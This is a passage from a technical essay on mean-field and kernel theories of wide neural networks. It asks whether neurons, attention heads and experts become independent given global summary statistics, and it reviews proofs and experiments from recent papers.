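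However, noise keeps the network away from the lowest loss, and in the analysis of Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, $\beta$ must grow in proportion to $D$ to keep this effect small. With so little noise, the neurons may take exponentially long to stop depending on their starting points. Glasgow and colleagues point out that this moves the exponential dependence from the width to the running time rather than removing it.

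### Neurons that barely move

Independence would be easy to explain if the neurons hardly changed during training, and in another well-known infinite-width limit they hardly do. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari multiply the output by a factor $\alpha$:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean-field scaling, in which each neuron must move far to change the output substantially. With a large $\alpha$, each neuron has to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far. The common choice of dividing by $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$ means $\alpha = \sqrt N$, so in a layer of 10,000 neurons each one moves about 1% as far. In this large-$\alpha$ regime, called the lazy or kernel regime, the network behaves like kernel regression, a standard statistical method, and the random starting weights determine the measure of similarity between inputs before training.

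Lazy neurons stay nearly independent because they stay near their independent starting points, so their independence is not evidence about learning. Their small correlations also matter for the output. In the toy network with $\alpha = \sqrt N$, two trained neurons still have a covariance of $-1/N$ and the output still equals $y$. But if we replaced the neurons with independent draws from their trained distribution, the output would miss $y$ by about 1, however wide the layer. Under the mean-field scaling, the same replacement causes an error of only $1/\sqrt N$, so we can neglect the correlations when the layer is wide.

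A single run can also pass from one regime to the other. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that, for large $\alpha$, training looks lazy at first and shows mean-field behaviour later, once the neurons have had time to move.

The mean-field and lazy limits also differ in what a network can learn. *Generalization and infinite width* (Vaintrob, 2026) describes a joint result with Kaarel Hänni about Bayesian networks of fixed depth. If a network can learn a function of binary inputs when its width and the number of examples are both polynomial in the number of inputs, then an infinitely wide mean-field network can also learn it from polynomially many examples. An infinitely wide lazy network may need exponentially many. Real networks aren't infinitely wide, and Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that it makes no sense to ask which regime a real network is in. It behaves like the mean-field limit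 in some ways and like the lazy limit in others.

### Training 2,048 neurons separately

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the mean-field picture directly by training a wide two-layer network on a simple target with two inputs, using unlimited data and a bounded activation function. Each neuron has two incoming weights, so we can plot it as a point in the plane. The trained neurons formed a cloverleaf. This rules out the lazy regime, where they would have kept the round, bell-shaped cloud they started from.

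They then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each from its own random start and without interacting with the others. The new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and a network made from them had nearly the same loss as the original.

Each new neuron was trained on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Combining these neurons can still reproduce the network, because the shared error only sets the force on each neuron and the neurons don't have to add up to it. New neurons subject to the same forces as the old ones should end up with the same distribution of weights, which would make their average close to the original $f$.

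This can't work if the frozen network makes no mistakes, because the data would then exert no force on a new neuron. The formula for noisy training suggests that a small error can be enough because a large $\beta$ multiplies it until it balances the weight penalty and the noise. Vaintrob and Greenspan left the experimental details to a later post and described the last step only as combining the neurons into a new model. The reading that fits the theory is that they averaged the neurons, as in the formula for $f$.

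The new neurons were independent by design, so the finding is that the network lost little without whatever coordination the original neurons had developed. A control makes this more convincing by showing that a background doesn't reproduce itself automatically. When the background came from a network closer to the lazy limit, the new neurons didn't line up with it.

However, the test was easy, because 2,048 points in a plane trace a cloverleaf in detail, and the sampling error of the neurons' average contribution is only about 2% of the spread of a single neuron's contribution. Neurons in practical networks have hundreds or thousands of incoming weights, and some of these neurons may be specialised.

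## What is the global summary in a deep network, and is it small?

In a two-layer network, the neurons influence one another only through the shared error. A neuron in the middle of a deep network also depends on the layer below, which supplies its inputs, and on the layers above, which determine how its activation affects the output. All of these layers change during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, showed that in a very wide network all of this influence passes through a few tables of averages in each layer.

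### The activation kernel and the gradient kernel

The initial weights are independent normal variables with variance 1, and each neuron divides its summed input by $\sqrt N$. The output is an average over the last hidden layer, divided by a constant $\gamma_0$. Values of $\gamma_0$ near zero give the lazy regime, in which the neurons barely change during training. Larger values make them change more.

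Each hidden layer has an activation kernel, which is the kernel from Hanin's random networks with training time added. For inputs $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ and times $t$ and $s$,

$$\Phi_{\alpha\alpha'}(t,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \varphi\big(z_{i;\alpha}(t)\big)\,\varphi\big(z_{i;\alpha'}(s)\big),$$

where $z_{i;\alpha}$ is neuron $i$'s pre-activation on input $\alpha$. The gradient kernel has the same form:

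$$G_{\alpha\alpha'}(t,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N g_{i;\alpha}(t)\,g_{i;\alpha'}(s), \qquad g_{i;\alpha} = \gamma_0 N\,\frac{\partial f_\alpha}{\partial z_{i;\alpha}}.$$

The number $g_{i;\alpha}$ measures how much the output on input $\alpha$ would change if we nudged neuron $i$'s pre-activation. The factor $N$ keeps this number from shrinking as the layer gets wider.

To see why averages are enough, consider the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer. If $\Delta_\alpha$ is the error on input $\alpha$, gradient flow changes the weight at the rate

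$$\frac{dW_{ij}}{dt} = \frac{\gamma_0}{\sqrt N}\sum_\alpha \Delta_\alpha\, g_{i;\alpha}\,\varphi(z_{j;\alpha}).$$

When we later add up neuron $i$'s inputs, the learned part of the weights multiplies the activations of the lower layer by earlier activations of the same neurons. Summed over $j$, these products are the lower layer's activation kernel, so

$$z_{i;\alpha}(t) = \chi_{i;\alpha}(t) + \gamma_0\int_0^t \sum_{\alpha'}\Delta_{\alpha'}(s)\,\Phi_{\alpha\alpha'}(t,s)\,g_{i;\alpha'}(s)\,ds.$$

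Here $\chi$ is the input that neuron $i$ would receive if its own incoming weights had stayed at their initial values. A matching equation gives the backward signal $g$ in terms of the gradient kernel of the layer above. The kernels also determine how the output changes. If we multiply each layer's gradient kernel by the activation kernel of the layer below and add up these products over all layers, we get the neural tangent kernel, which converts the current errors into the output's rate of change.

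### How the neurons become independent draws

The remaining difficulty is $\chi$, a sum over the initial weights. Before training, the activations in the layer below don't depend on these weights, so given the kernel, $\chi$ is normally distributed and independent across neurons. During training, the backward signal passes through the same weights and changes the layer below, so its activations come to depend on them. The Onsager term corrected for the same problem in the cavity calculation, where a unit's influence on the others returns to it. Bordelon and Pehlevan correct for it with two response functions in each layer, which measure how forward signals react to a small change in backward signals and vice versa.

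They then average over the initial weights, which gives an integral over all possible kernels and response functions. Each combination has weight $e^{NS}$, where $S$ doesn't grow with width. The Curie–Weiss model had the same structure, with the same consequence. In a very wide network, the kernels are almost always close to one set of values, at which $S$ is stationary, so they are the same in every training run. The part of $S$ that describes the neurons involves only one representative neuron per layer, so the neurons in a layer are independent draws from one distribution.

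To simulate a draw, we sample a random forward signal whose covariance is the activation kernel of the layer below, and a random backward signal whose covariance is the gradient kernel of the layer above. We then solve the two equations for $z$ and $g$ over all of training. Averaging products over many draws gives new kernels for the layer, and we repeat the procedure until the kernels stop changing. We have to solve all the layers together because each layer depends on a kernel from below and a kernel from above.

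Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on networks with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten small photographs. The predicted distribution of pre-activations matched the real one at the start and end of training. The kernels of real networks came close to the predicted ones at a width of about 500. They also tested a version of the theory without the response functions on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The simplified version worked in the lazy regime but failed once the neurons learned substantially, while the full theory stayed accurate.

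These tests measure single neurons and averages. As the random recurrent networks showed, a theory can predict both correctly even when many weak correlations between neurons add up. The theory also holds the number of inputs and the training time fixed as the width grows, and ten inputs to 2,500 neurons is a favourable ratio. At finite width, the kernels vary from run to run. Errors in the activation kernel accumulate forward through the network and are larger in later layers, while errors in the gradient kernel accumulate backward and are larger in earlier layers.

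### Weights and paths

Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019) proved in *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks* that independent neurons don't imply independent weights. Their result covers networks with at least three hidden layers, in which the weights next to the input and the output stay at their random initial values and only the others learn.

Most weights in the middle of such a network connect to the input and the output through a very large number of paths. The gradient for one of these weights is an average over the paths, which becomes predictable as the layers get wider, so the weight becomes independent of the others. But a neuron in the first hidden layer has only one set of weights from the input. Every weight leaving that neuron is trained using an activation that depends on that frozen set, so these weights remain dependent on it, and on each other, at any width.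 The same happens next to the output, where all the weights entering a neuron depend on its single frozen outgoing weight.

Araújo and colleagues therefore work with paths from input to output, each containing one weight from every layer. Two paths that share no neuron become independent as the width grows. For any path and any fixed training time, the expected distance between its real weights and ideal weights with exactly this dependence structure is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt N$, plus an error from the step size. In a network with five hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, two random paths have about a 0.12% chance of sharing a neuron, and among ten random paths, the chance that at least one pair does is about 5%. However, a set of disjoint paths can include at most 4,096 of the 16.8 million weights between two consecutive hidden layers.

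The result is less informative about neurons than it seems. Araújo and colleagues divide each sum by $N$ rather than $\sqrt N$, so differences between the initial weights average out. In their limit, every neuron in a middle layer computes the same function of the input. That function doesn't vary with the seed, so the neurons are independent across seeds only trivially, as constants are.

With Bordelon and Pehlevan's scaling, the neurons stay different. Weights that share a neuron are still dependent, because the update formula changes every weight into neuron $i$ in proportion to the same $g_i$, and every weight out of neuron $j$ in proportion to the same activation. For 4,096 neurons and $\gamma_0 = 1$, each change is on the order of 1.6% of the initial weight. But the changes are aligned across thousands of weights, so together they can alter a neuron's input as much as the initial weights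 do.

### Counting the entries

For 1,000 training inputs, an activation kernel at one moment has 500,500 distinct entries, about 3% of the 16.8 million weights between two layers of width 4,096. But the number of entries grows with the square of the number of inputs. At about 5,800 inputs, the kernel has as many entries as the layer has weights, and at a million inputs it has 500 billion.

Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory also requires the kernel at every pair of times. With 1,000 inputs and 100 recorded times, a single activation kernel has about 5 billion entries, roughly 300 times the number of weights. The gradient kernel is just as large. Bayesian theories do not require kernels across pairs of times because they describe the trained network without its history.

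This long list is nearly the same in every run, like the history of the shared error in a two-layer network, so we could recompute it from the data and the training rule. But to understand the network, we still need a short description of the list, and whether one exists depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. If ten directions accounted for the whole kernel, 9,955 numbers would specify it for 1,000 inputs.

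A linear network with one hidden layer is a case that we can solve completely. Suppose the inputs are all perpendicular to one another and have the same length, so that the kernel starts as a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that training changes it in only one direction, the list of correct answers $y$. The eigenvalue in that direction grows from 1 to

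$$\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\,\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, answers of $\pm1$ and $\gamma_0 = 1$, the eigenvalue in the learned direction reaches about 31.6, while the other 999 stay at 1. The learned direction holds only 3% of the kernel's total, so a list of the largest contributions to the variance would miss most of it. But everything outside that direction is exactly as it was in the random network, so a short description of the kernel needs only the learned direction, its strength, and a statement that the rest is unchanged.

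### Which directions can we leave random?

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves that something similar holds for nonlinear Bayesian networks with several layers, provided the target function is simple enough. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the activation function is bounded. The scaling matches Bordelon and Pehlevan's, with sums divided by $\sqrt N$ in the hidden layers and an average at the output.

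They measure the simplicity of a target by its reduced entropy,

$$s = -\frac{1}{N}\ln \Pr(\text{a random network has error at most } \varepsilon),$$

in the limit of large $N$. If $s$ is 5, a random network of 1,000 neurons fits the target with probability of about $e^{-5000}$, and one of 2,000 neurons with probability of about $e^{-10000}$. The cost per neuron is the same, so $s$ describes the target and not the width. Every target has a finite reduced entropy because a large enough network can memorise all $2^d$ answers, but memorising can make $s$ exponential in $d$.

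Reduced entropy also limits how dependent the neurons can become. The neurons of a random network have independent weights. Selecting the random networks that fit the target reduces the entropy by $Ns$ nats. This reduction equals the total correlation among the neurons plus the sum of each neuron's own departure from its random distribution, so the total correlation is at most $Ns$. For 1,000 neurons and $s = 5$, the bound is 5,000 nats, which is far too loose to establish independence. Vaintrob and Hänni instead take propagation of chaos from earlier work. In their version, the mean-field equations may have several solutions, and any fixed number of neurons in a layer become independent given which solution the network is in. When there are several solutions, the summary must include which one the network is in, as with the states of a magnet.

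The argument then splits the directions of a layer's kernel at an eigenvalue cutoff $\lambda_0$. Once we divide the kernel by the number of inputs, its eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most $1/\lambda_0$ of them can be as large as $\lambda_0$. With a cutoff of 0.01, there are at most 100 such "active" directions, however many inputs there are. This limit is arithmetic and holds for any bounded kernel, even an untrained one. The substantive claim is that we can redraw each neuron's behaviour along the remaining "lazy" directions from the random distribution it had before training.

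We can't just delete the lazy directions. Suppose a neuron has a variance of 1, half of which is spread over 10,000 directions with a variance of 0.00005 each. Deleting them all would halve the neuron's variance and change how often it saturates. Replacing them with fresh noise that has the same covariance preserves the variance.

What we lose is whatever the data taught the neuron along those directions. Vaintrob and Hänni bound the loss for any bounded quantity that depends on the neuron's values at $p$ inputs and doesn't change too steeply with them. Replacing the learned values by fresh noise changes its average by at most

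$$p\,c\,\sqrt{\lambda_0},$$

where $c$ is the average strength of the force that the data exerts on the neuron along the lazy directions. A direction with little random variation gives this force little to work with, which is where the factor $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ comes from. The proof also shows that $c$ is at most polynomial in $d$ when the reduced entropy is, after the removal of some extreme neurons that barely affect the output.

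The guarantee is weak for layers of ordinary size. With $p = c = 1$, an error of 0.01 requires $\lambda_0 = 0.0001$, which allows up to 10,000 active directions, more than twice the number of neurons in our layer. A real kernel may have far fewer. If each eigenvalue were half the one before, starting at 0.5, only 13 would exceed that cutoff. Whether the summary is small in practice therefore depends on how many measured eigenvalues exceed the theorem's cutoff.

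### Shrinking and enlarging a network

Vaintrob and Hänni use the division into active and lazy directions to turn an infinitely wide network into a narrow one, a step they call subsampling. They draw a limited number of neurons from each layer's distribution, reproduce their behaviour along the active directions, and give them fresh random weights along the lazy ones. They don't need to list the lazy part of the kernel, because random weights on the sampled neurons in the layer below produce noise with approximately the right covariance. If the reduced entropy is polynomial in $d$, the new network's width is also polynomial in $d$, and its output is close to the original's on all $2^d$ inputs at once.

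Cloning, by contrast, turns a narrow network of $W$ neurons per layer into a wide one by replacing each neuron with $m$ copies and dividing the weights between hidden layers by $\sqrt m$. Each neuron in the next layer then adds up $m$ equal contributions instead of one. The smaller weights and the new factor of $1/\sqrt{Wm}$ exactly offset this increase, so the wide network computes the same function as the narrow one.

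The copies don't have to be exact. Activations within a group of copies are equal, so the weights from that group into a neuron only need to have the right total. This means only about $d + W + 1$ quantities per neuron need to be near particular values, and the rest can stay random. A random wide network therefore has a reasonable chance, by the standards of reduced entropy, of imitating the narrow one.

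Together the two constructions prove that, for networks of any fixed depth, a network of polynomial width and weight size can compute a target accurately if and only if the target's reduced entropy is polynomial. Mean-field networks can learn these same targets, and no others, from polynomially many examples, whether the width is polynomial or infinite.

So infinite-width networks can learn the same classes of targets as finite ones, which makes the infinite-width description a reasonable place to look for the mechanisms of finite networks. But two networks that learn the same target may use different mechanisms. Vaintrob and Hänni also don't claim that practical training finds the Bayesian solution or that their constants are realistic. The exponents in their bounds grow with depth. A bound of the form $d^{2L}$, for example, with $L$ layers of weights and $d = 100$, would be $10^{12}$ for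 three layers and $10^{40}$ for ten. The theorem therefore gives useful numbers for almost no deep networks.

### Neurons with jobs

Vaintrob argues that neurons in mean-field theory are independent only given a collective structure, and that this structure can be complicated enough to encode an algorithm that depends on many neurons working together. This is a reply to the common objection that mean-field theory can't describe such algorithms because it treats neurons as independent.

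In Vaintrob's informal picture, every neuron in a layer has a job from a finite list. The weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is random, with a distribution that depends only on their two jobs. The number of jobs depends on the data and the task and may be large, but it doesn't grow with the width. The full theory uses kernels instead of jobs, which Vaintrob offers only as a rough translation.

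For example, suppose a network has to determine whether an even number of four inputs are $-1$. Some neurons in one layer could detect whether the first two inputs agree, and others could do the same for the last two. Neurons in the next layer would combine the results. The network needs neurons in each of these roles, but no neuron depends on a particular neuron in another role, because thousands of others fill that role equally well.

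If each of 4,096 neurons takes one of the two jobs at random, the number with the first job is typically within about 32 of 2,048, an error of 1.6%. A list of 100 jobs in each of two layers would need 10,000 average weights, plus the spread around each average and the share of neurons in each job, compared with 16.8 million individual weights. This size advantage disappears as the number of jobs approaches the number of neurons. In the extreme case of specialised neurons, only one neuron has a given job, and independent sampling may assign that job to no neuron.

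### Modular addition

Modular addition is a good test of this reply because the task has a known solution that needs many neurons. It is addition on a clock face: on a clock with $p = 113$ hours, 100 plus 20 is 7. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises an earlier experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who found strong evidence that a small transformer, the design behind most language models, learns to do this with trigonometry. It converts each number into a rotation around a circle, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and combines the two rotations into one that represents the sum. For numbers $n$ and $m$ and a possible answer $q$, the network computes terms like

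$$\cos\!\big(\theta(n+m-q)\big), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

for several whole-number frequencies $k$. Each term equals 1 when $q$ is correct.

Independent neurons could produce such a term as follows. Let each neuron add $\cos(\theta n + a)$ and $\cos(\theta m + b)$, square the sum, and send it to output $q$ with weight $\cos(\theta q + a + b)$, where the phases $a$ and $b$ are random angles drawn independently for each neuron. The square also contains unwanted terms, so a single neuron approximates the desired term poorly. Averaging over the random phases cancels the unwanted terms and leaves $\tfrac12\cos(\theta(n+m-q))$. With 1,000 neurons, the remaining error is about 0.03, compared with a peak of 0.5.

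A single frequency isn't enough, because the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for the next number on the clock face, which is too close to tell them apart. If we add all 56 distinct frequencies with equal strength, the total is 56 for the right answer and $-\tfrac12$ for every wrong one. The summary of this solution consists of the strength of each frequency, which is at most 56 numbers, and the rule that phases are random. By comparison, a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden neurons has about 1.39 million weights for the same task.

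Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a mean-field theory for networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function. "Grokking" is a sudden improvement on unseen examples after a long period of poor performance. They study Bayesian networks, so the improvement occurs as they vary the amount of data, the noise or the width, rather than over time.

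In their theory, the neurons are independent given the average kernel and the remaining error $t_\alpha$ on each input. For a network with one output, a neuron has incoming weights $w$ with probability

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N}\Big(\sum_\alpha t_\alpha\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\alpha)\Big)^{2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ set the spread of the incoming and outgoing weights before training. The first term favours small weights, and the second favours neurons whose activations match the remaining error. The error in turn depends on the distribution of neurons through the kernel, so the theory again requires self-consistency. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues reduced this whole system to one equation with one unknown and calculated where the transition occurs. The task itself treats all the frequencies alike, since their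 target is exactly the equal sum of 56 cosines, rescaled. This may be why one unknown is enough.

The theory predicts three phases, which differ in how many neurons have settled around non-zero weights that represent a feature of the target. With little data none have, past the transition some fraction have, and with still more data all of them have. The middle phase resembles a mixture of water and vapour. As more neurons represent the feature, the error shrinks, which weakens the pressure on the remaining neurons and keeps the two groups in balance. In Vaintrob's terms, each neuron independently takes one of a few jobs, and the shared error determines the proportion of neurons in each job.

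They worked through a second problem in which the target is a linear function plus a cubic one. There the theory has two unknowns, which measure how much of the linear part and how much of the cubic part the network still gets wrong. The transition depends on the combination

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

for $n$ examples, input dimension $d$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. For one version of the target, neurons begin to adopt the feature when $u$ reaches about 30.2. Doubling the number of examples multiplies $u$ by four, and doubling the width halves it if nothing else changes. The predicted distribution of a neuron's alignment with the target matched experiments before and after the transition.

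The theory explains feature learning better than it explains grokking itself. To simplify the equations, Rubin and colleagues replaced sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between performance on training examples and on new ones. Their simulations show the same feature learning with finite data, where that difference does appear.

One summary also may not describe every network trained on the task. Vaintrob reports that narrow networks trained by gradient descent learn the same trigonometric method as infinitely wide mean-field networks. But if each run used a different five of the 56 frequencies, the summary would need another 22 bits to record which five. Without those bits, the neurons would be dependent across seeds, because knowing one neuron's frequency would help predict the others'.

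## Can attention heads and other large parts become independent too?

Averages work well for neurons because a wide layer has thousands of them and each contributes very little. Larger parts, such as attention heads, are fewer, and each contributes more. Symmetry also guarantees less when there are fewer parts. The attention heads in a layer are exchangeable across seeds, like neurons, but for five heads out of 16, the finite version of de Finetti's theorem guarantees only that they are within a distance of 0.625 from a mixture of independent draws. Any closer independence has to come from the network's initialization and training.

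### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in a text or each patch of a picture. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them. From the list at position $s$, an attention head computes three shorter lists of $d_h$ numbers each: a query $q_s$, a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. It then scores how well the query at one position matches the key at another:

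$$A_{ss'} = \frac{q_s\cdot k_{s'}}{d_h^{\,\alpha}}$$

A function called softmax turns the scores for position $s$ into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values, and the layer adds the results from all its $H$ heads to the residual stream.

Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so the dot product is a sum of $d_h$ terms with random signs and grows like $\sqrt{d_h}$. This is why the usual choice is $\alpha = 1/2$. Training can make queries and keys correlated, and then the terms add up instead of cancelling. A scaling called μP, which aims to make networks of different sizes learn at the same rate, therefore uses $\alpha = 1$.

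### Large heads become identical

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, extended the kernel theory of deep networks to transformers. They first fixed the number of heads and let each head grow. Stable training by stochastic gradient descent then requires the exponent $\alpha = 1$. With a smaller exponent, the error signals propagated backwards through the network diverge after two or more steps, unless the initial query and key weights are so small that the initial attention scores vanish anyway.

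With $\alpha = 1$, the initial scores have a variance of about $1/d_h$. When $d_h$ is very large, they are all close to zero, so every head starts by averaging evenly over the positions. Each head's later scores depend on averages over its $d_h$ dimensions, which become predictable as $d_h$ grows. All the heads therefore change in the same way and finish with the same attention pattern.

The pattern is also the same in every run, so the heads are only trivially independent, like the middle-layer neurons in Araújo and colleagues' limit. The dimensions inside a head, however, become independent draws from a distribution. The whole layer can compute only what a single head could, which is a disadvantage for tasks that need several attention patterns.

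Bordelon and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained transformers on CIFAR-5M, a dataset of several million small synthetic images. After 2,500 steps with $\alpha = 1$, the variance of the attention variables across heads fell in proportion to $1/d_h^2$ as the heads got larger, but it didn't fall with $\alpha = 1/2$. The usual scaling can therefore keep heads diverse at practical sizes, even though it has no stable infinite limit.

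### Many small heads stay different

The result changes if we fix the size of each head and increase the number of heads. The heads then keep different attention patterns and become independent given head-averaged kernels, such as

$$V_{ss'}(x,x') = \frac{1}{d_hH}\sum_{h=1}^{H} u_{h,s}(x)\cdot u_{h,s'}(x'),$$

where $u_{h,s}(x)$ is the weighted average of values that head $h$ computes at position $s$ of input $x$. With enough heads, these kernels are the same in every training run.

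The dimensions inside a head remain dependent on each other. In a head of size 4, each score is a sum of only four products, so the score stays random, and it affects all four dimensions. Training also changes a head's keys in proportion to its queries, by an amount that depends on the head's whole attention pattern.

The summary is even longer than in a fully connected network because it compares positions as well as inputs. For 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, one kernel at one moment has about 524 billion distinct entries. The theory also assumes that the number of inputs, their length and the number of training steps stay fixed as $H$ grows.

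To test this limit, Bordelon and colleagues trained two-layer vision transformers with heads of size 4 on CIFAR-5M, using ten random starts. Adding heads tended to lower the test loss and made the runs more alike. Computing the infinite-head network's output would take too much computation, so they approximated it by averaging the outputs of their widest networks. Early in training, the squared difference between a network's output and this average fell in proportion to $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of heads. Later in training, adding heads reduced the difference less. They suggest this is because the kernels of a network with few heads have too low a rank.

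Independent heads would produce a rate of $1/H$, but so would heads with correlations of order $1/H$. The experiment also measured the network's output rather than the joint behaviour of its heads, so it is better evidence that the averages become predictable than that the heads become independent.

They also trained language models on C4, a large collection of web text, with the Adam optimiser. They started with four layers of eight heads, with eight dimensions per head, and increased one measure of the model's size at a time. Adding heads lowered the loss under both scalings. Enlarging the heads helped about as much as adding heads when $\alpha = 1$, and substantially more than adding heads when $\alpha = 1/2$, as we would expect if identical heads waste capacity. But the residual-stream kernels were almost the same under both scalings, so we may not be able to tell from these kernels whether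 the heads have become alike.

Practical models have far fewer heads than neurons. An average over 16 independent heads has a sampling error of 25% of a single head's spread, compared with 1.6% for 4,096 neurons. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) points out that the distribution of an untrained attention layer's output approaches a bell curve as the number of heads grows to infinity, but often doesn't follow one with a realistic number of heads.

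### Which parts of this are proved?

Bordelon and colleagues used path integrals, a method from physics, and stated their results informally. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) proves propagation of chaos for a simpler model with one attention layer, no residual stream, and an output that averages the heads. The heads in this model influence one another only through the shared prediction error, like the neurons of a two-layer network. For a fixed training time and small enough steps, the distribution of trained heads differs from its limit by about $1/\sqrt H$, times a constant. The proof uses Grönwall's inequality, so this constant may grow exponentially with training time.

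Huan and Yuan also show that small heads can become identical. Suppose the force on any head that moves slightly away from a shared state pulls it back. Under their conditions, heads that all start close enough to that state converge to it exponentially fast. Fixing the head size therefore allows diversity but doesn't guarantee it.

Other recent theorems are less informative about independence. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) draws the heads independently from a distribution and proves that the resulting transformer stays close to one with infinitely many heads. This is a law of large numbers, as the paper notes, and it assumes the independence we want to establish. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) handles infinite depth and infinitely many heads together, but leaves open the case in which the residual stream widens with the number of heads, which is how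 people usually build transformers. Bordelon and colleagues' calculation includes that case.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models replace the large fully connected block in each layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run.

This competition makes the experts dependent. If exactly $K$ of $M$ exchangeable experts run, the correlation between one expert running and another running is $-1/(M-1)$, which is $-0.33$ for four experts and $-0.016$ for 64. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the number of experts grows and the fraction that run stays fixed, the competition turns into a shared threshold, and each expert runs if its score is above it. The threshold becomes part of the global summary. Each expert then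 depends on the rest of the network only through averages over the other experts and over the residual stream. Inside an expert, each neuron likewise responds to averages over the expert's other neurons.

In their experiments, larger language models had almost the same loss curve as a small one early in training, but later reached a lower loss. The vision transformers also matched their limit most closely early in training. These results are evidence about averages and don't directly measure dependence between parts.

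Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, found that both limits for attention heads have counterparts for experts. With a few very wide experts and a router that combines them all smoothly, the experts stay identical throughout training unless something breaks the symmetry, such as running only the top few experts. When there are many experts of fixed width, they are independent draws from one distribution.

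When the number of experts and their width grow together, Vankadara and colleagues recommend giving every expert the same initial weights. If the experts start with independent random weights, the average of their $M$ initial outputs shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$, but learned changes that point in the same direction don't shrink, so the balance between the two becomes wrong as the model grows. In tests on small photographs, performance improved reliably with size when the experts shared their initial weights, but not when they started independently.

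But shared weights also create dependence. Neuron 5 in one expert starts as a copy of neuron 5 in every other expert, and the copies remain related during training. The experts are independent only once we know a set of averages with a separate entry for each neuron position. This summary grows with the width of an expert but not with the number of experts. Like the theory for attention heads, this result comes from a physics-style derivation, not a rigorous proof.

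### Populations of neurons

A module can also be a group of neurons with similar connections. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, built a model in which the number of groups and the size of the global summary are separate choices. The coupling from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$J_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{R} m_i^{(r)}\,n_j^{(r)},$$

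so the coupling matrix has rank $R$. Without external input, and once any initial activity outside these patterns has died away, neuron $i$ receives the input $\sum_r \kappa_r m_i^{(r)}$. The collective variables $\kappa_r$ obey

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i^{(r)}\tanh\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{R}m_i^{(l)}\kappa_l\Big),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. The numbers $m_i$ describe how neuron $i$ responds to the collective variables, and the numbers $n_i$ describe how it contributes to them.

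Each neuron is randomly assigned to one of $P$ populations and draws its $2R$ numbers from that population's bell-shaped distribution. In a large network, the collective variables follow equations that contain only the statistics of the populations. Given those variables, the neurons are independent across random draws of the network. The global summary doesn't need to include the population labels, because each label is part of its neuron's own draw.

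For $R = 2$ and $P = 3$, the populations have 44 statistics in total, compared with a million couplings for 1,000 neurons. Within one fixed network, the two collective variables determine the activity of all 1,000 neurons at any moment. The neurons are then trivially independent given those variables, but the variables still compress 1,000 activities into two numbers.

The rank sets the number of collective variables, and the populations determine how those variables can behave. A network with a single population can settle into at most two stable states, however high its rank. If that population is centred on zero, we can see why from the large-network equations, where the feedback to the collective variables is a fixed linear map multiplied by one common factor, the average slope of the hyperbolic tangent. Different populations can have different average slopes, which allows richer behaviour.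 With enough populations, a rank-$R$ network can approximate any system of $R$ variables over a bounded range.

Beiran and colleagues assume independent draws rather than deriving them from training, so we can only find out by experiment whether trained networks look like this.

### Keeping the dependence inside modules

In the infinite-head limit, the dimensions within a head stay dependent while different heads interact through averages. Saul and Jordan, in *Exploiting Tractable Substructures in Intractable Networks*, had already used this division as a method of approximation. They group units with values $\pm1$ into modules, keep every interaction inside a module, and replace the influence of other modules by its average. Unit $i$ of module $\mu$ then feels the field

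$$\tilde h_i^\mu = h_i^\mu + \sum_{\nu\neq\mu}\sum_j K_{ij}^{\mu\nu}\,\langle\sigma_j^\nu\rangle,$$

where $h_i^\mu$ is the unit's own field and $K_{ij}^{\mu\nu}$ is its coupling to unit $j$ of module $\nu$. We find the averages by repeated substitution, solving each module exactly in every round.

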